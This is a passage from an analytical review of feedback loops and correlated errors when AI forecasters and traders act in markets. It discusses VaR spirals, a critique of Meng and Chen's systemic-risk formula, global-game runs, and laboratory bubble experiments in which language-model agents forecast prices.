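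Capital can even change the sign of the gain. In the model by Danielsson and colleagues, volatility equals its fundamental level of 40% divided by 1 − r, where r is the effect of a price fall on the price by way of the institutions' capital. The volatilities they solved for therefore reveal the gain:

| Institutions' capital | Volatility | Gain r |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | −0.9 |
| 9.3 | 40% | 0 |
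| 4 | 59% | 0.32 |

An economist who measured the feedback when capital was 15 would correctly find that these institutions roughly halve the effect of news, but once capital has fallen to 4, the same institutions under the same limit increase that effect by almost half.

The gain can fall during a crisis. In the simpler spiral, forced sales cut the firm's position from 212 to 112 and its gain from 0.44 to 0.15. If other buyers then withdrew and price impact tripled, the gain would return to 0.44. So the gain rises in a crash only if buyers withdraw fast enough to outweigh the shrinking of sellers' positions.

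Calm data can't settle that question, however much of it there is. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a simple version of this with the equation

outcome = what past data predict + β × action + noise

If the record contains no action, β had no effect on it, so every value of β fits the record equally well. Each value still implies a different error once the forecaster starts to act. Firms do trade in calm markets, but they rarely make the forced sales that would reveal the spiral's gain.

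A backtest that omits β can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Schmitt compares a forecaster that uses a signal in full with a cautious one that uses a quarter of it. On past data, the full-signal forecaster has the lower average squared error, 0.25 against 0.81. If trading on a forecast lowers the outcome by 1.35 for each unit forecast, the cautious forecaster does better, with an error of 0.42 against 2.07.

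Randomised trades would help, because they vary the action for reasons unrelated to the market. Schmitt shows that they identify β in a linear model over a short horizon, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The result is harder to apply to a crash, because price impact typically grows with the square root of an order's size. An order 100 times as large moves the price about 10 times as far, so a linear extrapolation from small orders would overstate its effect tenfold. A shortage of buyers would push the error toward understatement.

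### What a limit takes away

A developer can choose how far a model moves in each update, but a firm above its VaR limit has to sell until it complies. Smoothing the firm's forecast, as in the example with memory, slows only part of the selling, because a loss of equity forces sales even when the forecast stays the same. Results about small learning rates therefore apply to the firm's risk model and not to the sales that follow a loss.

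The same constraint reduces the value of understanding the loop. In simulations, *Performative Market Making* found that dealers who accounted for the feedback significantly outperformed those who ignored it. They could do so because they were free to quote different prices. A bank that understood the spiral perfectly could hold spare equity in advance, but once over its limit, it would have to sell like any other bank in that position.

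### Meng and Chen's combined formula

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, bring performative prediction and market crashes together in one formula:

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ (phi) is the fraction of institutions that use AI, and ρ (rho) is the correlation of their signals. β is the strength of the feedback from a share's price to its fundamental value, and λ′ (lambda prime) is the price impact of trading. The paper puts r between 0.15 and 0.35, so the multiplier 1/(1 − r) is between 1.18 and 1.54, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

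The mechanism starts with an error that the AI programs share. If the error makes their forecasts too pessimistic, the programs sell together and the price falls below the fundamental value. The low price then harms the business, for example because lenders charge it more to borrow, and in each period the fundamental value falls by a fraction β of the gap between it and the price. Meng and Chen add that programs retrained on these prices will make even more pessimistic forecasts.

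That last step appears in their text but not in their equations. In the model, an AI signal is always the true value plus an error, and no program ever retrains. In the basic version, β would be the same even if every developer stopped retraining. So the formula describes a feedback from share prices to companies, which is neither the retraining loop nor the VaR spiral.

Meng and Chen also interpret the λ in the denominator inconsistently. They define λ as inverse market depth, so a low λ means a deep market, in which a large trade barely moves the price. In their model, λ falls as AI spreads because market makers can partly predict the correlated orders, so by their definition AI deepens the market. Yet they describe this fall in λ as AI adoption that "erodes the market depth", and they rely on it to claim that r grows faster than adoption.

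The formula divides by price impact, so r is highest when trades move prices least. In the VaR spiral it is the reverse, since a forced sale does more harm when it moves the price further. Elsewhere Meng and Chen assume that price impact rises under stress, which in their formula would make the feedback weaker in a crisis. If r were proportional to price impact instead, their own equation for λ would make it grow more slowly than adoption. (The faster growth is slight in any case. If the shared error varies as much as fundamental value does, λ is only about 8% lower at their estimated adoption and correlation than in a market without AI.)

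Their estimates are φ = 0.70, ρ = 0.60 and β = 0.28, which multiply to about 0.12. Getting from there to the range 0.15 to 0.35 requires λ′ to be between about 0.34 and 0.78, and the main text gives no estimate of λ′.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that β is the weakest of the three. They derive it from how long gaps between share prices and analysts' estimates of value persist, with about 28% of a gap remaining after one period. This reduced-form estimate describes a pattern without isolating its cause. Gaps could persist because prices change companies, because investors take time to learn, or because the same news affects many companies. It is even unclear whether more persistent gaps imply a higher or lower β, since in the model's equation a higher β moves value towards price, which closes the gap sooner if the price stays where it is. Meng and Chen suggest measuring β properly during an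 outage at an AI vendor, which would supply the kind of outside variation that Schmitt requires.

The holdings data are much more extensive, covering 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. They come from Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their US shareholdings every quarter. Meng and Chen limited the main comparison to managers with at least $500 million and to the 38 quarters through the end of 2022. They measured the similarity of portfolios on a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical proportions). Average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, with a peak of 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

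Form 13F doesn't show who uses AI. To track its spread, Meng and Chen counted regulatory filings of all kinds that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The number of such filings rose from 196 in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020, but it reflects what companies disclose, not how anyone trades. The adoption share of 0.70 comes from the trend in portfolio similarity, so that trend can't also be independent evidence that adoption caused it, as the theory predicts.

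Portfolios can also converge without AI. If a few giant companies grow faster than the rest, managers who keep their shares will end up with more similar portfolios. Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI using a manager's earlier "technology receptivity", measured as the share of the manager's 2013–15 portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks. That sounds more like a taste for large, popular companies. They do control for index investing and very large companies, and the measure still predicts convergence among managers who hold no index funds. They call the causal evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

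One of their tests bears on whether AI adds a loop of its own. They argue that firms forced to reduce leverage would do so at different speeds, so their returns should spread apart under stress, while the returns of AI users who share an error should stay as close together as before. In stressed quarters, the spread was 1.08 times its calm level among institutions that disclosed AI use, an increase that could easily be chance, and 1.41 times among the others. But there were few stressed quarters, so failing to detect a change among AI users is weak evidence that none occurred. Firms with identical VaR limits might also sell at the same speed, in which case the test couldn't distinguish a shared risk rule from a shared AI error.

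The 18–54% figure is the formula's output for a chosen range of inputs. No one has observed AI causing losses of that size, and the intraday price moves in the paper's crash examples come from the model itself.

### Abrupt runs without retraining

Crises could become more abrupt even if no program retrained. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, show this with a global game, a model in which players see slightly different evidence and must guess what the others will do. Each trader decides once whether to stay or to run, by selling or withdrawing money. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c and brings in a larger amount, b, if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, θ, a number between 0 and 1.

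Consider a trader whose evidence leaves them exactly undecided. In this kind of game, that trader regards every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero at

θ* = c/b

If c/b is 0.4, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.4.

AI may give traders more precise evidence, which would make their behaviour around the threshold much more uniform without moving the threshold. If each trader's evidence can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, 15% of traders run needlessly at a resilience of 0.45, while at 0.35, 65% run and there is a crisis. If the largest error is only 0.01, nobody runs at 0.45 and everybody runs at 0.35.

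But if the evidence that all traders see is precise enough compared with what each knows privately, the same resilience can lead either to everyone staying, because they expect the others to stay, or to everyone running. The threshold then no longer determines which will happen. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make this situation more likely, because many systems rely on the same data and similar methods.

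Speed does move the threshold. Let AI traders always get out in time and human traders succeed only with probability p. With a share μ (mu) of AI traders,

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI traders, 0.3 when they make up half the market and 0.4 when they make up all of it. The threshold rises because each trader who can leave quickly does more damage to those who stay. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would therefore survive with no AI traders but fail in the other two cases.

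This model has no prices, balance sheets or repeated rounds, so it can't be used to estimate how large the losses would be. Common signals are enough to make a run possible in it, which contradicts a broad reading of Meng and Chen's result that correlated signals without feedback leave the multiplier at one. They prove this only for a particular class of market models. If every developer stopped retraining, the run threshold would not change, and a firm that had lost money would still have to sell to meet its VaR limit.

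## Self-fulfilling forecasts in laboratory markets

Researchers who model markets have to assume how an AI trader forecasts, but experimenters can observe it by putting people or language models into a small artificial market. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict a price, and the average of their predictions sets that price. After each period, participants see the latest prices and revise their forecasts, and the revised forecasts set the next price. The language models do this without being retrained.

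### People in two opposite markets

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe an experiment with 78 people in thirteen markets of six. Some markets were self-fulfilling and the others self-defeating:

self-fulfilling: price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05 + noise

self-defeating: price = (123 − average forecast)/1.05 + noise

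In both markets, the self-fulfilling forecast is 60, and a one-unit rise in the average forecast moves the price by 1/1.05, or about 0.95, upward in one market and downward in the other. If everyone repeated the last price as their forecast, a gap of 20 between the price and 60 would take about 60 periods to shrink to 1 in either market, longer than the experiment's 50 periods.

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) found large price fluctuations in self-fulfilling markets. Prices in some of these markets were still swinging when the experiment ended, whereas prices in the self-defeating markets typically settled within ten periods.

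The payments help explain the difference. Each forecast earned up to 1,300 points, with fewer points for larger errors and none for errors of 7 or more. If all six people forecast 80, the price in the self-fulfilling market is about 79, and each person earns 98% of the maximum. In the self-defeating market, the same forecasts lead to a price of 41, and everyone earns nothing.

The trend coefficient, the share of the latest price change that a forecaster projects into the forecast, averaged 0.67 in the self-fulfilling markets and zero in the self-defeating ones.

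A second design produced much larger bubbles. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, asked six people per market to forecast the price of a share two periods after the last one they had seen. The rule was

price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3)/1.05

The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and a bank account pays 5% interest. The fundamental price is therefore 3/0.05 = 60, the amount that would earn 3 per period in the bank. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate and could have calculated this price, but they didn't know the pricing rule or how many others were forecasting. The software rejected forecasts above 1,000, and participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

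Five of the six groups formed bubbles, and the average peak was about 790, or 13 times the fundamental price. Hommes and colleagues linked the bubbles to trend chasing. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, found that bubbles in an experiment of this kind tend to grow faster than exponentially, as traders keep raising expectations that are already too high.

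### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran the first pair of markets again in 2024 with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two OpenAI language models. The prompts followed the human instructions closely and told the agents which kind of feedback the market had.

Both models followed trends in the self-fulfilling market and ignored them in the self-defeating one, as people had. GPT-4's trend coefficients were close to the human average, and GPT-3.5's were higher. In the self-fulfilling market, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings that did not settle, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60. In the self-defeating market, GPT-3.5 needed about 25 periods to settle and GPT-4 needed 10 to 15. The agents differed from one another less than people did.

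GPT-4 settled when each prompt included the agent's last three or five answers, but did not settle in either market when the prompt included only the last one. Every prompt contained the full price history, so the extra answers mainly added the agent's own earlier reasoning.

In markets of GPT-3.5 agents, the agents' written explanations were a poor guide to when a bubble would turn. In the period when the price stopped rising, one agent wrote that it expected a further rise but entered a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to randomness in the model's output.

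### Fifteen models and a price of 60

These results and some early trading experiments suggested that language models might calm a market. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that this depends heavily on the model. They rebuilt the 2008 share market with six agents, 50 periods, a fundamental price of 60 and the hidden limit of 1,000. They tested 15 models, at first with six copies of the same model in each market, and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

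| Forecasters | Runs | Share with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
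| Ten other models | 6–20 each | 0% | 95 or less | – | – |

The peak prices are averages over all runs, including those without a bubble. OLMO-Think's average of 954 is almost the highest price possible, because six forecasts of 1,000, the maximum allowed, give a price of 955. The limit on forecasts therefore determined how high these bubbles went, and probably when they ended.

Only some of the ten models that never formed a bubble were good forecasters. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash predicted 60 or very close to it throughout. The other seven, among them GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, kept the price fairly near 60, but at least 79% of their agents made correctable errors in a consistent direction.

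Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when models have middling ability and extrapolate aggressively. Weak models don't project a price curve upwards, and the strongest ones calculate the fundamental price. This is a loose pattern based on only 15 models, and o3 is an exception, since it was a strong model for its time but formed a bubble in every run.

Some of the stronger models may also have recognised the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 named the 2008 study, and o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations of its forecasts. None of the models could correctly state how high the human bubbles had gone. Recognition alone can't explain why some models predicted 60, since o3 recognised the study too.

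### How trend-following adds gain

The bubbles formed even though the price moves by only 0.95 for each unit of forecast, which on its own should let the loop settle. They could form because the gain of the whole loop also depends on how forecasters turn the new price into their next forecast.

Suppose everyone uses the rule

forecast = last price + g × (last price − the price before it)

where g is the trend coefficient. Let x_t be the distance of the price from 60 in period t. Putting the rule into the pricing formula gives

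1.05 × x_t = (1 + g) × x_{t−1} − g × x_{t−2}

This holds for both the 2008 market and the self-fulfilling market of 2009, because in each the newest price that forecasters know is the one from the period before. To solve it, try distances that change by the same factor λ every period. The factor has to satisfy

1.05λ² − (1 + g)λ + g = 0

The product of this equation's two solutions is g/1.05. When g is between about 0.64 and 1.56, the solutions are complex numbers, so the price swings around 60 and the size of the swings is multiplied by √(g/1.05) each period. The swings shrink when g is below 1.05 and grow when it is above. Below 0.64, the price returns to 60 without swinging, and above 1.56, it moves further and further from 60 in one direction.

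The table starts each market with a price of 60 followed by one of 65.

| Trend coefficient g | What the price does next | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8, 64.5, 64.3, 64.1 | drifts back |
| 1 | up to 80, down to 46, up to 70 | shrinking swings |
| 1.1 | up to 87, down to 22, up to 114 | growing swings |
| 2 | 74, 91, 122, 178, 279, 461, 788 | runs away |

If forecasts rise by one unit, the price rises by 0.95. A trend-follower then sees both a higher price and an upward move, and raises the next forecast by 0.95 × (1 + g), or 2.9 units when g = 2. One period later, the forecasting rule subtracts that same price as the starting point of the next change, which reverses part of the increase. Because of this correction, the threshold for g is 1.05 rather than 0.05.

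The algebra also explains how a bubble can start falling without hitting a limit. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues were surprised that GPT-3.5's bubble fell, since nothing in the pricing formula stops a rise. But the price in the second row of the table also peaks without a limit, at 80. Dividing by 1.05 takes a larger amount off a higher price, so the rise slows, and trend-followers extrapolate the slower rise.

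The two human experiments differ in how far ahead people had to forecast. Someone who forecasts one period ahead and expects the last change to repeat has a coefficient of 1, just inside the threshold. Someone who forecasts two periods ahead and expects the change to repeat twice has a coefficient of 2. The same belief that the trend will continue produces fading swings when people forecast one period ahead and a runaway bubble when they forecast two. At g = 2, the price rises from 65 to 788 in seven periods, about as fast as in the bubbles that Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think formed. People took about twice as long, so they presumably projected more cautiously.

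In the self-defeating market, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.025, so even weak trend-following makes errors grow. This is consistent with the human trend-following coefficient of zero.

Fast growth alone doesn't prove that forecasters are making mistakes, because every forecast can come true in what economists call a rational bubble. If today's price is 160 and everyone expects 165 tomorrow, the formula gives (165 + 3)/1.05, which is 160. Such a bubble continues only if the price's distance from 60 grows by exactly 5% a period, and at that rate the distance takes 92 periods to grow from 10 to 900. The observed bubbles grew much faster. Saxena and colleagues could show statistically that growth exceeded 5% in 95% of Qwen3-14B's bubbles and 80% of the human ones, but in only one of o3's six.

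Experiments provide evidence that the forecasting rule causes the bubbles. Qwen3-14B has a switch that turns off the reasoning it writes before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off and asked the agents to look for quadratic or exponential trends, and bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. The market was the same in all three cases.

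Language models also over-extrapolate trends in real market data. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave models past returns on real shares. These returns tend to reverse in the short run, but the models forecast that the trends would continue, and this tendency was hard to remove.

How much trend-following a market can absorb depends on how strongly its price responds to forecasts. If the price moves by s for each unit of forecast, the threshold for g is 1/s. A market with a response of two-thirds would tolerate coefficients up to 1.5, and without any trend-following it would shrink a gap of 20 to below 1 in eight periods. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, compare the laboratory markets with games in which players repeatedly guess a number that depends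 on everyone's guesses. Choices in those games typically converge quickly, while the markets converge very slowly if at all.

Evans, Hommes and colleagues show in theory that the response weakens as forecasters look further ahead, and in their laboratory markets even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters led to convergence. The response of 0.95 therefore makes convergence difficult, and a real market could converge considerably more easily.

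### Six different models in one market

Real markets contain agents from several developers, so Saxena and colleagues built a market from one copy each of six models. In markets made up of copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. R1-Llama and Gemma had never formed bubbles, though their forecasts were biased, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had predicted the fundamental price.

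Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs. The runs differed only in the random numbers the models use to choose their words. In 30% of runs the price stayed close to 60 throughout, and in another 18% it moved around without forming a bubble. In six runs (12%), the bubble came after 25 fairly calm periods, so anyone who stopped the test halfway would have judged those markets stable. With less random settings, bubbles formed in 55% of 20 runs and 41% of 17, but none formed late.

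Two bubble-prone agents out of six should not be enough to cause a bubble by themselves. In the trend-following equation, stability depends on the group's average coefficient, whether the remaining forecasters insist on 60 or repeat the last price. If two agents have a coefficient of 2 and four have zero, the average is 0.67 and the market settles. If two of those four also have a coefficient of 2, the average is 1.33 and the market doesn't settle. This is a simplification, since the models often extrapolate along curves, but it suggests why the market was about as likely to settle as not. The outcome depended on whether enough of the other agents followed the trend.

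If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept predicting 60, the price could not have passed about 655, even with the other four predicting the limit of 1,000. In several runs it went well above that, so at least one of the two must have raised its forecast.

### Two ways of joining a bubble

To see how the switch happens, Saxena and colleagues placed a single copy of Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by predicting 60 but abandoned that forecast. The change was reasonable because five agents with a coefficient of 2 push the average coefficient to 1.67, so a bubble forms whatever the sixth agent does, and an agent that predicts 60 while the price is 300 earns nothing.

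The two models changed their forecasting strategies in different ways. GPT-5 Mini changed gradually, first blending the fundamental price with the trend and then relying on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began estimating what the other agents would predict and basing its own forecast on that. Its explanations sometimes cited the pricing formula, which isn't in the instructions, so the formula probably came from its training data.

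| Market | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall to half the peak | Sixth agent's earnings per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |

GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubble, while Gemini-3-Flash made it shorter and sharper. Gemini-3-Flash changed the rise by only half a period, so the main evidence that it amplifies volatility is the faster crash. The difference in earnings is clearer. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents around it, which averaged 406, and Gemini-3-Flash earned more than its neighbours, which averaged 388.

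The agent that steadied the market was therefore the one its owner would have replaced. Even Gemini-3-Flash earned well under half of the possible 1,300 points, so its predictions of the bubble were far from accurate. Each agent in a market of six also supplies a sixth of the average forecast. One agent among thousands could not change the shape of a bubble in this way, but thousands of copies of the same model could.

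### When agents trade

In all these markets the agents only forecast, and a formula replaces the trading. With human participants, this makes the market more stable. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, compared groups that only forecast, only chose how much to buy or sell, or did both. The forecast-only markets were the most stable. Mispricing was much larger in the other two, and when people did both tasks, some prices peaked at more than three times the fundamental value. Most people also did not choose the trade that their own forecast implied.

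Trading experiments with language models have given milder results, but their findings conflict. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), 20 copies of a model traded for 30 periods in a share worth 14, with three markets for each of six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about 1 of the share's value. The price was typically off by 4 to 5 with GPT-3.5 and Grok-2, and by about 21 in the average human market. When all six models traded together, one market in three formed a bubble, which was smaller than the usual human one.

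*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a closely related market with 20 periods and 14 models. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as in human experiments. The typical miss was below 0.1 for DeepSeek V3 and almost 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the same family. Telling every agent to chase momentum raised the average price from about 17 to 22, and telling them to focus on fundamentals lowered it to about 15. This is further evidence that the forecasting rule drives the mispricing.

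Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which took part in both experiments, typically missed by 0.7 and 0.9 respectively in the first but by 4.3 and 5.3 in the second. Differences in the prompts or the length of the market could explain the gap, as could the small number of runs. A model's result in one set-up evidently doesn't carry over even to a very similar one.

The word "bubble" also refers to price rises of very different sizes. Saxena and colleagues set the threshold at five times the fundamental value, which would be a price of 70 in these trading markets. Llama 3.1 70B's typical miss of 11 corresponds to a price of about 25. However, the trading markets made large bubbles harder in other ways, so this difference does not show that trading itself makes language models less prone to bubbles. Agents could not borrow or sell shares they didn't own, and Ouyang and Sui's instructions stated that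 the share was worth exactly 14. In the forecasting market, an agent had to calculate the value of 60 for itself and needed no money to push the price up.

Mixing models had no consistent effect either. Ouyang and Sui ran markets with equal numbers of agents from two models. Pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3 reduced mispricing well below the level GPT-4o Mini produced alone. In other pairs, mispricing was about as large as when the worse model traded alone.

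### Newer models and longer loops

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, and the change between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 shows that such results can quickly become outdated. The three models that predicted the fundamental price of 60 in *Machine Spirits* were among the most capable it tested. But predicting that price is an easy test when a model forecasts alongside copies of itself, because all the copies make the same calculation. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini abandoned the fundamental price as soon as following the trend paid better, and a more capable successor might do so sooner.

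Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, had 50 GPT-5 agents play a game without prices to extrapolate. The agents predicted how many of them would join an activity that is worth more to each participant when more people take part. For each entry fee, economic theory identifies a turnout that comes true if everyone expects it. Compared with that turnout, the agents systematically predicted too few participants when the fee was low and too many when it was high. Their forecasts moved closer together when they saw records of earlier rounds in which turnout had moved steadily in one direction, but not when the records were uneven. Since the agents' joint behaviour produces these records, a market that has been swinging would supply the less helpful uneven ones.

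None of these experiments retrains a model on the prices it helped to create, so an agent that follows a trend for 50 periods still forecasts the same way when the next market starts. Retraining could teach it that steep rises end in crashes, or that projecting the trend earns points, if most of the records come from the rising phase. The second outcome would raise the trend coefficient from one version of the model to the next, and a market that began below the threshold could then cross it without any change in its rules or the number of agents.

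## Agents that make the same mistakes

Six copies of one language model in a laboratory market tend to make the same errors (correlation), and their combined forecasts shape the prices they then see (feedback). Either can occur without the other, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other, though writers on AI and markets often treat them as a single danger called monoculture.

### One without the other

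Models can make correlated errors without a feedback loop, as they do on law exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' answers don't affect Colombian law, so there is no feedback to make these shared errors grow.

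Feedback can occur without correlation, as it would in a hundred distant towns that each had their own travel-time app trained only on local traffic. If every app's loop had a gain of −1.2, traffic swings would grow in every town. But jams in different towns would be unrelated, so the swings would largely cancel in the average across towns.

When agents share a loop, the two effects multiply. In the earlier market, each forecaster raises the outcome by 0.1 per unit of forecast, so with nine forecasters the gain is 0.9 and the outcome settles at 500. The table shows the standard deviation of the outcome around 500 when each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

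| Correlation of errors | Forecasters always aim at 500 | Forecasters copy the last outcome, new errors each round | Forecasters copy the last outcome, same errors each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 67 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 90 |

In every column, nine agents that make identical errors move the outcome three times as far as nine that make independent errors, because independent errors partly cancel. Feedback multiplies the movement by 2.3 if the errors are new each round and by 10, or 1/(1 − 0.9), if they persist. Language models are probably closer to the last column, where errors persist, because a model's tendencies stay the same until a developer changes the model.

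The gain is 0.9 in every row. Correlated errors enlarge the push that enters the loop, but they don't determine whether the loop settles. With twelve forecasters the gain is 1.2, and the outcome diverges even if their errors are independent.

Feedback can also make agents' forecasts correlate even when the agents don't share a flaw. In the first row, with new errors each round, the nine forecasters' errors are independent, but their forecasts have a correlation of 0.32 because they all copy the same outcome.

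Agents may also act alike because they are all correct. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models price patterns that fade as traders exploit them, a self-defeating loop. In its formula, AI trading weakens a pattern at a rate proportional to ρ, the correlation between the programs' signals. With the paper's chosen figures, the time a pattern takes to lose half its strength falls from 58 months without AI to 18 months with it. The formula implies that at ρ = 0, AI trading does not weaken the pattern at all. Yet every program in the model detects the true pattern and trades on it, so their trades would push the price the same way even if their errors were unrelated.

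### The floor under averaged error

Suppose n agents each make an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the summed errors has n terms of σ², one for each agent, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

The first part shrinks towards zero as agents join. The second part, ρσ², doesn't contain n, so adding agents can't reduce it.

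The average of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent agents:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
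| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, and the last 990 add almost nothing. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in practice, makes a thousand agents equivalent to only 91.

When the effective number is low, the agents' errors also add up to a large joint push. The standard deviation of the summed errors is σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)), which is about 22 times as large for a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 as for a thousand independent ones.

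The formula omits bias that all the agents share. Correlation measures whether errors vary together, so if every agent forecasts 10 units too high on average and the rest of their errors are independent, ρ is zero. Averaging more agents' forecasts does not remove the 10-unit bias.

### How alike language models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than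 one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which means the three models together are only as informative as about 1.2 independent ones. It puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap between models and people.

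More accurate models seem more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were accurate overall or had something in common, such as a developer. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

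### Better traders and a shared falsehood

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same pattern in trading decisions and then put language-model traders in a simulated market. They split each order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, so it pushes the price towards the value. The remainder reflects other influences, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions.

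Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, price momentum, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, removed the corrective part by regression, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs with higher average capability, whether measured by MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning, or by a rating based on people's votes between models' answers. The remainder's variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 and an effective number of at most 2.1.

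The capability result is plausible and agrees with Kim and colleagues, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six of them. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. Averaging five answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A higher ρ raises the floor, ρσ², only if σ² doesn't fall enough to offset it. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report σ² only for the whole panel, not how it changes with capability.

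They also found no significant effect of a shared provider and concluded that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. This evidence is thin, because their table of capability scores lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them contain only three same-provider pairs. Kim and colleagues, using a much larger sample, did find an effect of shared characteristics.

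The simulated market ran for 100 rounds and contained one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The traders saw a noisy estimate of the true value, and the price moved in proportion to the average net order. Ross and colleagues ran five simulations for each combination of model and market share.

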